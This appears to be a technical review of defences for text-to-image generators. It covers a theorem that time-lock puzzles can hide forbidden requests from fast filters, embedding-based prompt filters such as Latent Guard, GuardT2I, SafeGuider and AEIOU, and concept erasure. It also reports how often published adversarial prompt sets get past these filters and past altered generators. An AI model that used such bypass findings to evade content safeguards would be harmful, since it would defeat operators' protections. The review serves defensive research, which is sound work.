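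The review also mentions faster conventional attacks on structured lattices, which exploit OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Its refutation does not rule out one-way functions, because they only have to be too hard to reverse in polynomial time, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential but still slower than polynomial.

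The assumption that time-lock puzzles exist is more open to challenge. Ananth and Lin note that these puzzles are impossible in the classical random oracle model, which treats a hash function as a source of perfectly random answers. A time-lock puzzle therefore needs mathematical structure beyond scrambled data, and someone may learn to exploit that structure. Their own puzzle avoids this problem because it is a quantum state, but an attacker cannot type a quantum state into a prompt. If the attacker and the model share a secret key and need to hide only one request, the proof requires no unproved assumption.

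### From constructed models to image generators

The theorem's main weakness as a guide to practice is that it relies on $M'$, a model nobody would train by accident. $M'$ contains a routine for extracting puzzles from its prompts and solving them, and Ball and colleagues call its behaviour contrived. The theorem shows that every model $M$ has a counterpart $M'$ that a fast filter cannot protect, but it leaves open whether a good filter could protect $M$ itself.

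The formal version has two further limits. First, in the main theorem, the length of the hidden request grows only with the logarithm of $\lambda$. For $\lambda=2048$, that is some small multiple of 11 bits, and 11 bits can distinguish only 2,048 messages. The request is therefore more like the number of an entry in a list already stored in $M'$ than a new sentence. Second, the bound $\delta$ shrinks more slowly than cryptographers usually require, so a filter may keep a small advantage over guessing. The versions with keys remove both limits, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

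Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that seemed contrived have been exploited before. They cite the 2016 theft of over 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, through a flaw that had looked purely theoretical. Their reply is somewhat persuasive for chatbots, because a capable chatbot can follow instructions to decode a text and so may do part of what $M'$ does without anyone having designed it to. The October 2025 experiment relied on this ability.

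The theorem's argument is much weaker for image generators. The text encoder usually passes the prompt through a fixed number of layers once, and the image-making network learned to remove noise. Neither learned to carry out a long calculation described in a prompt, and the first Stable Diffusion struggled even with simple arrangements of objects. The theorem applies more closely to a service in which a language model reasons about the request before the generator draws it.

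A filter can also have more computing power than the generator it protects. Llama-Guard-3, for example, is a full language model, and it can protect a generator that processes text only through CLIP. The argument that an equally capable filter could replace the model fails here as well, because a filter that understands prompts perfectly still cannot generate images. Operators can also choose how large the gap in computing power is. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) points out that most software puzzles fix a number of computing steps rather than a length of time. If the filter may take as many steps as the generator, it can solve any puzzle that the generator can, although each request then requires roughly twice as much computation.

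Ball and colleagues did not prove Quanta Magazine's conclusion that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. For today's image generators, the case rests mainly on the simpler argument about two readers, which gives good reason to expect the filter and generator to disagree on some prompts. That argument doesn't establish how common these disagreements are or how hard they are to find, which determines how useful a filter is.

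### A filter that shares the generator's encoder

Detectors such as Latent Guard and SafeGuider read $E(p)$, the generator's own embeddings of the prompt. In a generator like Stable Diffusion, the picture depends on the prompt only through these embeddings, so the probability of a forbidden picture is

$$h(E(p))=\Pr_{z}\bigl[g(E(p),z)\text{ is forbidden}\bigr]$$

where $g$ is the image-making part and $z$ the random starting noise. Two prompts with the same $E(p)$ have the same chance of producing a forbidden picture. A filter that works from $E(p)$ therefore has all the information about the prompt that can affect the picture. It also costs little, because the generator has to compute $E(p)$ anyway.

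The theorem does not directly cover this filter, because the filter has access to part of the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that black-box access is not enough for safety, and sharing an encoder is one way to provide more. Whether their proof could be adapted depends on which part of the generator solves the puzzle. If the text encoder solved it, $E(p)$ could already contain the solution for the filter to use. If the image-making network solved it, $E(p)$ could contain only the unsolved puzzle, which would not help a fast filter.

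Real generators pose a milder version of the same difficulty, because the filter has to estimate $h$ without running the image-making network. A small classifier learns to approximate $h$ from examples, so even with a shared encoder it can misjudge what the generator will draw from embeddings unlike those it was trained on.

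## The case for filters that read the generator's own embeddings

An adversarial prompt can produce a picture of a forbidden subject only if its embeddings represent that subject in some form, however innocent or garbled the words look. Several research teams have therefore built filters that read these embeddings. As generators adopt full language models as text encoders, these filters also benefit from a larger model than most operators would run just for filtering.

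The forbidden subject can be present in the embeddings without being easy to find. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) plotted CLIP's embeddings of safe and unsafe prompts and saw no clear boundary between them, so a filter needs some way to separate the two.

### Latent Guard

Latent Guard works like a word list but compares meanings instead of spellings. The operator supplies a list of forbidden concepts, such as "murder", and the filter checks whether the prompt's embeddings contain any of them. The operator can add a concept at any time, for example the name of a newly elected president.

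To train the filter, Liu and colleagues had a language model write unsafe prompts around each concept, then rewrite each prompt with the concept removed and the rest unchanged. For example, "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". The two sentences have the same subject and structure, so the filter can tell them apart only by the concept. The full dataset, CoPro, has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. The researchers trained the filter on 578 of the concepts and kept the other 145 for testing.

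The generator's text encoder turns the concept and the prompt into embeddings. A small trainable layer then combines them through cross-attention, the mechanism by which a prompt guides a picture, with the query $Q$ coming from the concept and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the prompt. For the concept "murder", the layer can learn to give the token "murdered" a large weight and "a" and "man" small ones. It produces an embedding $h_c$ of the concept and an embedding $h_{p,c}$ of the prompt in relation to that concept, so the same prompt has a different embedding for each concept on the list. The layer has 1.3 million parameters, and the encoder stays unchanged.

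Training adjusts the layer to reduce a contrastive loss, a number that is small when each concept is close to its own unsafe prompt and far from other prompts. A common form, for one concept, is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s_u/\tau}}{e^{s_u/\tau}+\sum_n e^{s_n/\tau}}$$

Here $s_u$ is the cosine similarity between the concept and its unsafe prompt, and each $s_n$ is the concept's similarity to a prompt that should be far from it, such as the safe twin or any other prompt in the training batch. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and the safe twin is the only other prompt. If both prompts are equally similar to the concept "murder", the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the similarities are 0.8 for the unsafe prompt and 0.2 for the safe one, the loss falls to about 0.002.

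The filter needed the safe twins, especially to detect adversarial prompts. Liu and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a filter rates a random unsafe prompt as riskier than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. Training without safe prompts lowered the AUC from 0.908 to 0.587 on adversarial prompts, but only from 0.985 to 0.922 on prompts that named the concept outright.

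In use, the filter computes the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, between the prompt and every listed concept. It blocks the prompt if any distance is below a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\min_c\,\bigl[1-\cos(h_c,h_{p,c})\bigr]<\gamma$$

Suppose a concept has the embedding $(1,0)$ and a prompt has $(0.8,0.6)$. Both have length 1, so their similarity is $1\times0.8+0\times0.6=0.8$ and their distance is $1-0.8=0.2$. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter blocks the prompt. A prompt at $(0.6,0.8)$ has a distance of 0.4 and passes, unless it is close to another concept on the list. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes about a millisecond, because the operator can compute the concepts' embeddings in advance.

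The table gives the share of prompts that each filter classified correctly. About half the prompts in each test were harmless, so a filter that blocked nothing would score about 0.5.

| Unsafe prompts in the test | Word list | Latent Guard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the concept | 0.805 | 0.868 | 0.747 |
| Use a synonym | 0.549 | 0.828 | 0.764 |
| Adversarial | 0.587 | 0.829 | 0.867 |

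The language model did better on adversarial prompts, but it had 7 billion parameters and took 0.383 seconds per prompt. Latent Guard's accuracy on adversarial prompts was 0.819 for the 145 concepts kept out of training, almost as high as for the concepts it was trained on. Comparing CLIP's unmodified embeddings gave 0.504, no better than guessing, so the improvement came from the trained layer. The adversarial prompts came from an existing attack on the text encoder. They test whether Latent Guard can detect a meaning that isn't apparent from the words, but they weren't designed to mislead its trained layer.

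Latent Guard was less accurate on prompts from other sources. Even with the threshold retuned for each dataset, its accuracy was 0.794 on one public dataset and 0.701 on another, which combined harmless captions with I2P, a collection of harmful prompts from users of image generators. Accuracy also depended heavily on its list of blocked concepts. Removing half of them lowered accuracy on the first dataset to 0.600. An operator can therefore adapt the filter easily but has to anticipate which subjects need blocking.

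*PurifyGen* (2025), which describes a method for removing unsafe content from prompts, identifies a problem with comparing embeddings only to forbidden concepts. An embedding with many dimensions can be close to both safe and unsafe concepts, or to neither. The method measures each token's distance from a list of safe concepts and a list of unsafe ones, and treats the token as risky unless the safe list is closer. If the small example also had a safe concept at $(0.6,0.8)$, the prompt at $(0.8,0.6)$ would have a cosine distance of 0.04 from it and 0.2 from the forbidden concept, so this rule would class the prompt as safe. Latent Guard uses safe examples during training but compares new prompts only with forbidden concepts.

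### GuardT2I

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GuardT2I*, translate the embeddings back into ordinary language and check the translation. They added cross-attention layers to a pretrained language model so that it could take in the generator's embeddings, then fine-tuned it on 10 million image captions. The text encoder turned each caption $p$ into embeddings $E(p)$, and the model learned to reproduce the caption from them by minimising

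$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P\bigl(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},E(p)\bigr)$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the caption's tokens. The loss is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability, given the embeddings and the tokens before it. This training needed no adversarial prompts and no labels for safe and unsafe text. The researchers deliberately left sexual captions in the data so that the model would learn to put such content into words.

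The model reproduces an ordinary prompt almost word for word. Given the embeddings of "A rose pattern with many different flowers", it wrote the same sentence with "and roses" at the end. It cannot reproduce a garbled adversarial prompt, because it was trained only on captions, so it tends to write a plain description of what the embeddings convey, which often names the forbidden subject.

GuardT2I then applies two checks. It searches the reconstruction for 25 forbidden words, and it uses a separate model to score how closely the reconstruction resembles the original prompt. The rose pattern scored 0.98, while published examples of adversarial prompts scored between 0.01 and 0.37. On four collections of adversarial prompts, the similarity check alone had an average AUC of 0.946, compared with 0.597 for the word search alone and 0.956 for both together.

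A moderator can read the reconstruction to understand why the filter blocked a prompt. The whole procedure takes 0.059 seconds and can run during the generator's run of about 18 seconds, so it causes no delay.

The similarity check blocks any prompt that the language model reproduces badly, even a harmless one. Yang and colleagues found false alarms on prompts with rare terms, though they consider these less serious because the generator also has trouble depicting such terms.

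In the GuardT2I paper's own tests, the filter's AUC averaged 0.968 over six collections. At the threshold that caught 95% of the adversarial prompts, GuardT2I also blocked an average of 19.26% of harmless ones, ranging from 0.35% for the easiest collection to 41.67% for the hardest. With the threshold set to block 5% of harmless prompts, the attack success rate averaged 11.68% over five collections.

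### Conflicting results for GuardT2I

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reported much worse results for GuardT2I, which let through only 27.17% of harmless captions from the Conceptual Captions dataset and 52.34% from COCO. Its false positive rates were therefore about 73% and 48%, too high for any commercial service.

Two other teams also tested GuardT2I. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AEIOU*, chose the threshold that gave the best balance between missed prompts and false alarms on their training data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, chose the threshold that blocked 5% of their harmless test prompts. All four teams used adversarial prompts from three published attacks, called MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D:

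| Test of GuardT2I | Harmless prompts blocked | MMA-Diffusion missed | Ring-A-Bell missed | P4D missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 5% (set in advance) | 10.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | 73% and 48% | 17.7% | 0.8% | 11.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 7.8% | 16.4% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Li and colleagues, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5% (set in advance) | 43.8% | 15.4% | 51.7% |

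The figures in the first row are attack success rates, so they may understate the share of prompts that passed the filter. The prompts also differed somewhat between teams, because Wang and colleagues generated some new ones.

Qi and colleagues' GuardT2I blocked about six times as many COCO captions as Wang and colleagues' did, but missed about as many adversarial prompts. A much stricter threshold could explain the false alarms, because it makes a filter of this kind block more of everything, but it should also have caught many more adversarial prompts. Qi and colleagues give no threshold for GuardT2I in their description of the filters they compared.

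The choice of harmless prompts explains part of the difference. Conceptual Captions takes its descriptions from web pages, and they use a more varied vocabulary than COCO's descriptions of everyday scenes. GuardT2I struggles with rare terms, so it would raise more false alarms on Conceptual Captions. That would not explain why one team found a false positive rate of 48% on COCO and another found 7.8%. Wang and colleagues had removed captions that contained sensitive words, but few descriptions of everyday scenes contain any.

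The most likely remaining cause is that the teams ran the filter differently. If the language model reconstructed ordinary captions badly, perhaps because it did not match the text encoder, the similarity check would raise many false alarms without catching more attacks. Qi and colleagues' results fit this pattern. This explanation is an inference, and checking the reconstructions of the blocked captions would confirm or refute it.

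Li and colleagues' results also conflict with the original ones, but here both teams set the false positive rate at 5%. Averaged over five generators, with nudity and violence weighted equally, GuardT2I caught about 40% of unsafe prompts. This average is low partly because GuardT2I caught only about 21% of the violent prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its word list consists mainly of sexual terms, though an operator could extend it. On the nudity collections alone, GuardT2I caught 59%.

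Estimates of how much GuardT2I catches at false positive rates of 5% to 8% range from about 60% of sexual prompts in the least favourable test to nearly 90% in its developers' own test. In the test by Wang and colleagues, it caught 71% of all harmful prompts. All three retests come from papers that introduce a competing detector, whose developers had more reason to tune their own system than GuardT2I.

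### SafeGuider

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the table of embeddings has 77 rows of 768 numbers. SafeGuider passes only one of these rows to a small classifier: the row for the end-of-sequence token, which the tokenizer adds to mark the end of the text. In CLIP, each token's row depends only on that token and the ones before it, so no earlier row can reflect the whole prompt.

Qi and colleagues first checked whether this row differs between harmless and adversarial prompts. They used maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two sets of points have the same distribution. Compared with harmless captions, prompts containing meaningless inserted strings scored 0.993, while prompts that replaced explicit words with innocent ones scored 0.496. The garbled prompts were therefore the easiest to detect from their embeddings, although their purpose is the hardest for a person to recognise. Part of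 the gap may come from the strings themselves rather than the harmful content, since a harmless prompt full of them would also look unlike a caption.

The classifier is a three-layer neural network. Qi and colleagues had 19,860 examples: 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 prompts with substituted words and 2,000 with inserted strings. They used about 80% for training and the rest for testing. For each prompt $i$ the network produces a safety score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises

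$$L=-\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{\text{safe}}\log p_i-\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\log(1-p_i)$$

where $N_s$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of safe and unsafe examples. A harmless caption with a score of 0.9 adds only 0.105 to its group's total, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.303. Averaging each group separately gives the two groups equal weight even though they differ in size. In use, the filter accepts a prompt that scores above 0.5.

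SafeGuider's miss rate ranged from 0.01% to 5.48% across nine sets of harmful prompts. It was highest on the sexual prompts in I2P, which use ordinary words, and at most 1.12% on prompts with inserted strings. The 0.01% presumably means that no prompt passed, because other filters' results imply that one of the sets with that rate has only about 243 prompts. SafeGuider wrongly flagged 0.70% of the harmless captions from Conceptual Captions and 0.15% of those from COCO. An open-source text classifier, which has no access to the generator's embeddings, missed 25% of the sexual prompts in I2P and blocked about 35% of the COCO captions.

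None of these prompts targeted SafeGuider in particular, a harder case that Qi and colleagues tested separately.

When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it looks for a safer version by deleting tokens instead of simply refusing the prompt. It first removes each token in turn and ranks the tokens by how much their removal improves the safety score. A beam search then tries combinations of deletions, keeping only the six best candidates at each stage. The goal is a version with a safety score above 0.8 whose end-of-sequence embedding still has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original. For example, it might delete the last word of "a man gets murdered", and the generator would then draw an ordinary picture of a man.

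This helps people who worded a request carelessly, and a false alarm still produces a picture. But it is less safe than refusing, because some explicit material remains. Across six sets of sexual prompts, the procedure removed between 81.71% and 93.32% of the nudity that an automatic detector found in the original pictures. On average it added about 12 seconds to a generation time of 65 seconds, almost all of it for the search.

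Using one row also weakens the theoretical argument for a shared encoder, because that argument applies to the whole table of embeddings. Two prompts with the same end-of-sequence row can still differ in other rows, and the image-making network uses all of them. SafeGuider therefore relies on the end-of-sequence row summarising the prompt well, which its test results support but do not guarantee.

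### AEIOU

Wang and colleagues argue against using CLIP's final embedding to detect harmful prompts. They plotted the final embeddings of more than 35,000 prompts and found considerable overlap between harmless and harmful ones. Qi and colleagues had seen clearly separate clusters, but they used different prompts, and a plot shows at most three of an embedding's hundreds of dimensions.

A text encoder has many attention heads, each of which extracts different information from the prompt before the next step merges their outputs. After merging, much stronger signals about the rest of the prompt can hide a sign of harmful content from a few heads. Some heads separated harmless prompts from violent ones, others separated them from sexual ones, and some did neither. AEIOU therefore takes the output of every head before the merge.

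For each head, the method finds the direction that best separates the two kinds of prompt:

$$u=S_w^{-1}(\mu_m-\mu_b)$$

Here $\mu_m$ and $\mu_b$ are the head's average outputs for harmful and harmless prompts, and $S_w$ measures how much the outputs vary among prompts of the same kind. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, which average $(3,1)$ for harmful prompts and $(1,0)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $(2,1)$. If the first number varies four times as much as the second within each group, dividing by the variation gives $(0.5,1)$, so the second number gets more weight because it varies less. AEIOU measures how far a new prompt lies along each head's direction and averages the results over all heads (144 in CLIP's text encoder).

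With 2,000 training prompts, AEIOU caught 98.3% of harmful prompts and blocked 0.85% of harmless ones. A version trained without adversarial prompts did almost as well. In the same tests, Latent Guard caught 50% of harmful prompts and blocked 14% of harmless ones. AEIOU took 0.64 milliseconds per prompt. Versions for two larger encoders, including T5, caught more than 97% of harmful prompts.

Another experiment suggests that the score reflects harmful content. Wang and colleagues used AEIOU to identify the tokens that contributed most to the scores of 100 harmful prompts, then deleted them. The original prompts produced 87 forbidden pictures, and the shortened ones produced 5.

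Everything about the prompt that reaches the image-making network passes through the final embeddings, so the heads contain no further information that could affect the picture. They can only make the relevant information easier to extract. A head may also respond to something that later layers remove, in which case AEIOU would block a prompt that would have produced a harmless picture.

### Harmless prompts that are not captions

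Qi and colleagues took their harmless prompts from collections of image captions, as did Wang and colleagues. Many of their harmful prompts came from people using image generators, who often add an artist's name or a list of visual styles. A filter could partly learn to distinguish captions from users' prompts, and it would then block many harmless requests on a real service. AEIOU's results are consistent with this. Trained on five harmful and five harmless examples, it caught 91.7% of harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 2.8%, which suggests that the two groups were easy to tell apart.

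Style cannot be the whole explanation, because AEIOU also caught nearly all the harmful prompts in a set of sexual captions. The false positive rates are therefore more doubtful than the detection rates. Measuring false positives properly would require harmless prompts from ordinary users, including some about medicine, art and other subjects close to forbidden ones. SafeGuider's harmless examples did include a few borderline prompts, such as a caption about bridesmaids' dresses in nude tones.

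An operator can set the threshold on such prompts directly. Li and colleagues do this by comparing a new prompt's risk score $s$ with the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of $n$ harmless prompts that they did not use in training:

$$p_{\text{safe}}(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

For each new prompt, the system divides one plus the number of harmless prompts that score at least as high by one plus the total number of harmless prompts. It stops the prompt if the result is at or below a chosen level. With 200 harmless prompts and a level of 0.075, it stops a prompt if at most 14 of them score at least as high, because $15/201$ is about 0.0746. If 15 do, the result is about 0.0796 and the prompt passes. On average, this keeps the false positive rate at or below 7.5%, provided that future harmless prompts come from the same population as the 200. A threshold set on captions does not guarantee this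 rate for users' prompts.

*InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, uses a more demanding benchmark of 10,000 prompts derived from real images, including harmless ones that closely resemble forbidden requests. One describes a round blue robot animal without ears that resembles the protected character Doraemon, but does not name the character. InGuard uses the generator's own text embeddings to grade each prompt. It blocks the unsafe ones, adjusts the embeddings of the merely risky ones and leaves the rest alone. A further check partway through generation stops some of the remaining harmful pictures.

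On five recent generators, including versions of Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, the complete InGuard system had a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8%. A conventional combination of a separate text filter and an image checker was no safer, and InGuard reduced the disturbance to harmless requests by 57.5% to 73.5% relative to it. These results support using the generator's embeddings in current models. But the benchmark's harmful prompts are ordinary descriptions, so it does not test how well InGuard handles adversarial ones.

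### Changing the encoder

*Keep It CALM* (2026) suggests that much of an embedding-based filter's method can carry over to a new encoder. Its experiments removed a component shared by many unsafe prompts from the embeddings of three encoders: the original CLIP, a larger version and T5. In all three, this changed the embeddings of unsafe prompts more than those of harmless prompts, even harmless prompts on similar subjects. The size of the effect differed between encoders, so a threshold that suits one may not suit another.

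Qi and colleagues adapted SafeGuider to FLUX.1, which uses both CLIP and T5. They reused the existing classifier for CLIP and trained a new one for T5. The miss rate on I2P's sexual prompts was 6.44%, slightly higher than on Stable Diffusion.

The SafeGuider paper also suggests running the filter on any generator by encoding the prompt separately with CLIP. This is convenient, but if the generator uses a different encoder, the approach loses its main advantage, which is that the filter and the generator represent the prompt in the same way.

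### Following the prompt into the image-making network

The filters described so far predict from the text encoder's output what the generator will draw. Li and colleagues let the generator begin drawing and then examine its internal activity. Classifier-free guidance already runs the image-making network with and without the prompt at each step, so they subtract one set of internal activations from the other:

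$$D_t=H_t^{p}-H_t^{\varnothing}$$

Here $H_t^{p}$ and $H_t^{\varnothing}$ are the activations at step $t$ with and without the prompt, and their difference $D_t$ is the prompt's effect on the network. The detector summarises $D_t$ by the average and typical size of each channel. A channel is one of the network's internal measurements across the image. After steps 5, 10 and 15 out of 50, a linear classifier decides whether to continue. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each generator and forbidden subject on 144 examples of the subject and 256 harmless prompts, none of them adversarial.

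At a false positive rate of 5%, this method caught an average of 92% to 96% of unsafe prompts, depending on the generator. Latent Guard and GuardT2I each caught 40% to 43% in the same tests. The method's own developers made this comparison, but its advantage is plausible because the detector measures the network's response to the prompt instead of estimating it from the embeddings.

Getting the extra information takes computing time, because the generator runs the first 15 steps even for a prompt that is then blocked. Stopping there still saves more than 60% of the time needed to finish the picture. The method also needs the second run of the network at each step, without the prompt, which operators of generators such as FLUX.2 [dev] would have to add.

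## The case for changing the generator itself

A text filter has to recognise every request for a forbidden subject, because the generator can still draw it. If the generator could not draw the subject, no wording would produce it, and the operator would not need to filter requests for it. The protection would also be included in any copy of the weights, whereas a separate filter would not.

Developers can either remove unwanted material from the training data or alter an existing generator. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides the alterations into fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights, and interventions during image generation.

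### Filtering the training data

Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, with little harm to ordinary pictures. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well pictures matched harmless captions using the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the caption and the picture, multiplied by 100. Version 2.1 scored 24.53, compared with 24.56 for version 1.4.

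But version 2.1 can still draw nudity. Qi and colleagues obtained sexual images from it for 60% of the sexual prompts in I2P and 92% of those in Ring-A-Bell. Automatic filters miss some images in a very large collection, and a model can probably also construct a nude figure from what it learns about skin, bodies and poses from harmless pictures.

Comparisons between the two versions are hard to interpret because version 2 also replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a different text encoder. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) reports that MMA-Diffusion's prompts produced nudity 76.7% of the time on version 1.4 and 21.2% on version 2.0. For Ring-A-Bell, the figures were 89.5% and 86.3%. MMA-Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to make its prompts, so the change of encoder may explain much of the drop in its success rate.

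Filtering also has to happen before training. A company that later decides to forbid another subject would have to train a new model, so researchers looked for ways to remove a subject from a finished model.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure by fine-tuning trains a copy of the generator to treat a forbidden concept as the original treats a harmless one. Kim and Qi give the general form, here in the notation used for guidance:

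$$\min_\theta\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{erase}})-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_{\text{target}})\right\|^2$$

The original network, with fixed weights $\theta_0$, estimates the noise in a latent image $z_t$ from the embeddings of a harmless phrase, $c_{\text{target}}$. A copy of the network, with adjustable weights $\theta$, estimates the same noise from the embeddings of the forbidden phrase, $c_{\text{erase}}$. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the two estimates agree. If the forbidden phrase is "Van Gogh" and the harmless one is "artist", a request for a Van Gogh then produces a painting in no particular style. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a widely tested method from 2023, instead derives its target by reversing classifier-free guidance to steer away from the concept.

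The formula constrains the network only at the embeddings that the developer chose. Other embeddings may produce the same picture, and can still do so after training. SafeGen depends less on wording because it changes the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another and do not take the prompt as input.

Direct editing skips the training. The network computes the keys and values for cross-attention by multiplying each token's embedding by a matrix $W_0$, and a developer can solve for a replacement $W$ that minimises

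$$\left\|Wc_{\text{erase}}-W_0c_{\text{target}}\right\|^2$$

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, $W_0$ leaves them unchanged, and "cat" is $(1,0)$ and "dog" is $(0,1)$. To erase cats but keep dogs, $W$ must send both words to $(0,1)$. This determines $W$, because every other embedding is a mixture of those two. If "tiger" is $(0.8,0.6)$, $W$ sends it to $(0,1.4)$, which points in the same direction as "dog", so the edit has erased tigers too. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which makes it possible to protect many other words, and practical methods add terms to the formula to do this. One method, MACE, removes up to 100 concepts, and another makes more than 1,000 edits at once.

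### Steering during generation

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a term to the usual guidance that steers the image away from a list of unsafe concepts, without changing the model's weights. Other methods adjust the prompt's embeddings before they reach the network that generates the image, and PromptSafe learns additional embeddings that make the result safer.

An operator can set the strength of SLD. In tests by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, the weakest setting removed between 5% and 14% of the nudity that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced, measured by the number of exposed body parts a detector found. The strongest setting removed between 74% and 83%, but the CLIP score for harmless captions fell from 24.56 to 23.03.

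### Training a steadier text encoder

A different approach is to make the text encoder less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this in June 2025 with a method called LEAF, which fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder to pull altered text back towards the embedding of the original:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{p_i'}\left\|E_0(p_i)-E_\theta(p_i')\right\|^2$$

Here $E_0$ is the original encoder, $E_\theta$ is the copy being trained, $p_i$ is a caption and $p_i'$ is a version of it with at most $k$ characters inserted, deleted or replaced. The maximum selects the version whose embedding is furthest from the original caption's, and training then reduces that distance. If the caption's embedding is $(1,0)$ and the worst version's is $(0.6,0.8)$, the squared distance is $0.4^2+0.8^2=0.8$. Moving the worst version's embedding to $(0.9,0.1)$ reduces the squared distance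 to 0.02.

Checking every possible version would take too long, so LEAF tests a fixed number of random changes and keeps the worst one. The researchers trained with $k=1$ and rejected changes that produced another English word, such as "beer" from "bear". Without this rule, the encoder worked less well with CLIP's image encoder.

To measure the effect, they used CLIP to sort news stories into four topics while an attacker changed one character in each. Accuracy rose from 44.5% to 63.3%, while accuracy on unaltered stories hardly changed. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the fine-tuned encoder also kept pictures closer to the original captions:

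| Characters changed | CLIP score, original encoder | CLIP score, LEAF | Stopped by image checker, original encoder | Stopped by image checker, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 0.64% | 0.46% |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 2.16% | 0.62% |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 2.70% | 1.44% |

The captions were harmless, so the last two columns show how often small changes to them produced a picture that the checker flagged as sexual, rightly or wrongly. LEAF made this rarer because it kept the picture closer to a harmless original.

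If the original prompt is a forbidden request, the same training works against safety. A misspelt version might get past a word list, and a more robust encoder would then help the generator draw what the user meant. LEAF alone therefore makes the generator follow the user's intent more faithfully but doesn't make it safer.

Using LEAF for the generator's text encoder could make filtering easier when the filter uses that encoder's embeddings. Suppose that moving an embedding by a distance $d$ changes the filter's risk score by at most $Ld$, and that a plain forbidden request scores $m$ above the threshold. The filter then also blocks every altered version within a distance of $m/L$. With $m=0.4$ and $L=0.5$, that distance is 0.8. In the Stable Diffusion tests, changing two characters lowered the cosine similarity to the original to 0.33 with the ordinary encoder and 0.73 with LEAF. For embeddings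 of length 1, these are distances of 1.16 and 0.73, so this filter would be certain to catch the typical altered version with LEAF but not with the ordinary encoder. A separate text classifier would gain nothing, because it does not use this encoder.

The only direct evidence comes from a substitute task. Abad Rocamora and colleagues noted that some content filters rely on CLIP, and tested whether altered captions still retrieved the right photograph. When two characters were changed, the right photograph came first 40.2% of the time with LEAF, compared with 30.7% for ordinary CLIP. LEAF also made it easier to recover a caption from its embedding, raising the share of words recovered from 34.4% to 46.4%. This might help a filter such as GuardT2I, which translates embeddings back into words, but it might also help attackers who search for wording that matches a chosen embedding.

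LEAF's main limitation is that it covers only changes to characters. The researchers did not study changes to whole tokens, which many gradient-based attacks on image generators use.

### How altered generators fared against adversarial prompts

Qi and colleagues, who developed the SafeGuider filter, also tested generators altered by ESD, SLD at its medium setting, and SafeGen. They generated three images for each prompt and used a nudity detector to identify sexual ones. The table shows the attack success rates:

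| Prompts | ESD | SLD-Medium | SafeGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion, made with gradients | 51% | 91% | 19% |
| Ring-A-Bell, sexual | 85% | 100% | 41% |
| P4D | 78% | 97% | 70% |
| I2P, sexual, written by users | 32% | 55% | 54% |

These results contradict the claim that an altered generator needs no guard. SafeGen did much better than the others on MMA-Diffusion's prompts but not on I2P's ordinary-language prompts, so a defence that works against one kind of prompt may not work against another.

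A success rate can also hide a partial improvement. On MMA-Diffusion's prompts, ESD removed 81% of the exposed body parts that the unaltered generator produced, even though about half the prompts still gave a sexual image. SLD-Medium produced slightly more nudity than the unaltered generator.

Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues reported much lower rates for ESD: 6.2% on MMA-Diffusion, 23.2% on Ring-A-Bell and 2.7% on P4D. They judged one image per prompt. If Qi and colleagues counted a prompt as successful when any of its three images was sexual, that difference explains part of the gap. But a 6.2% rate per image gives at most $1-(1-0.062)^3$, or 17.5%, over three images, still far below 51%.

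The teams must therefore have differed in something else, such as the selection of prompts, the detector's threshold or the version of ESD. The results for P4D suggest that the difference was in the prompts or the detector. In the DiSCO tests, the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for only 34.1% of P4D's prompts, which implies at most 71% over three images. Qi and colleagues found a higher rate, 78%, for ESD. The success rate of any one method is thus very uncertain, although both teams found that some prompts defeated every altered generator they tested.

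### Newer erasure methods

ESD and SLD date from 2023, and later methods have resisted attacks better. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) compared several methods on I2P, MMA-Diffusion and a third set of adversarial prompts. Attacks succeeded notably less often against three newer methods than against ESD and the direct-editing method UCE. The most robust, ConceptPrune, zeroes out the neurons associated with the forbidden concept.

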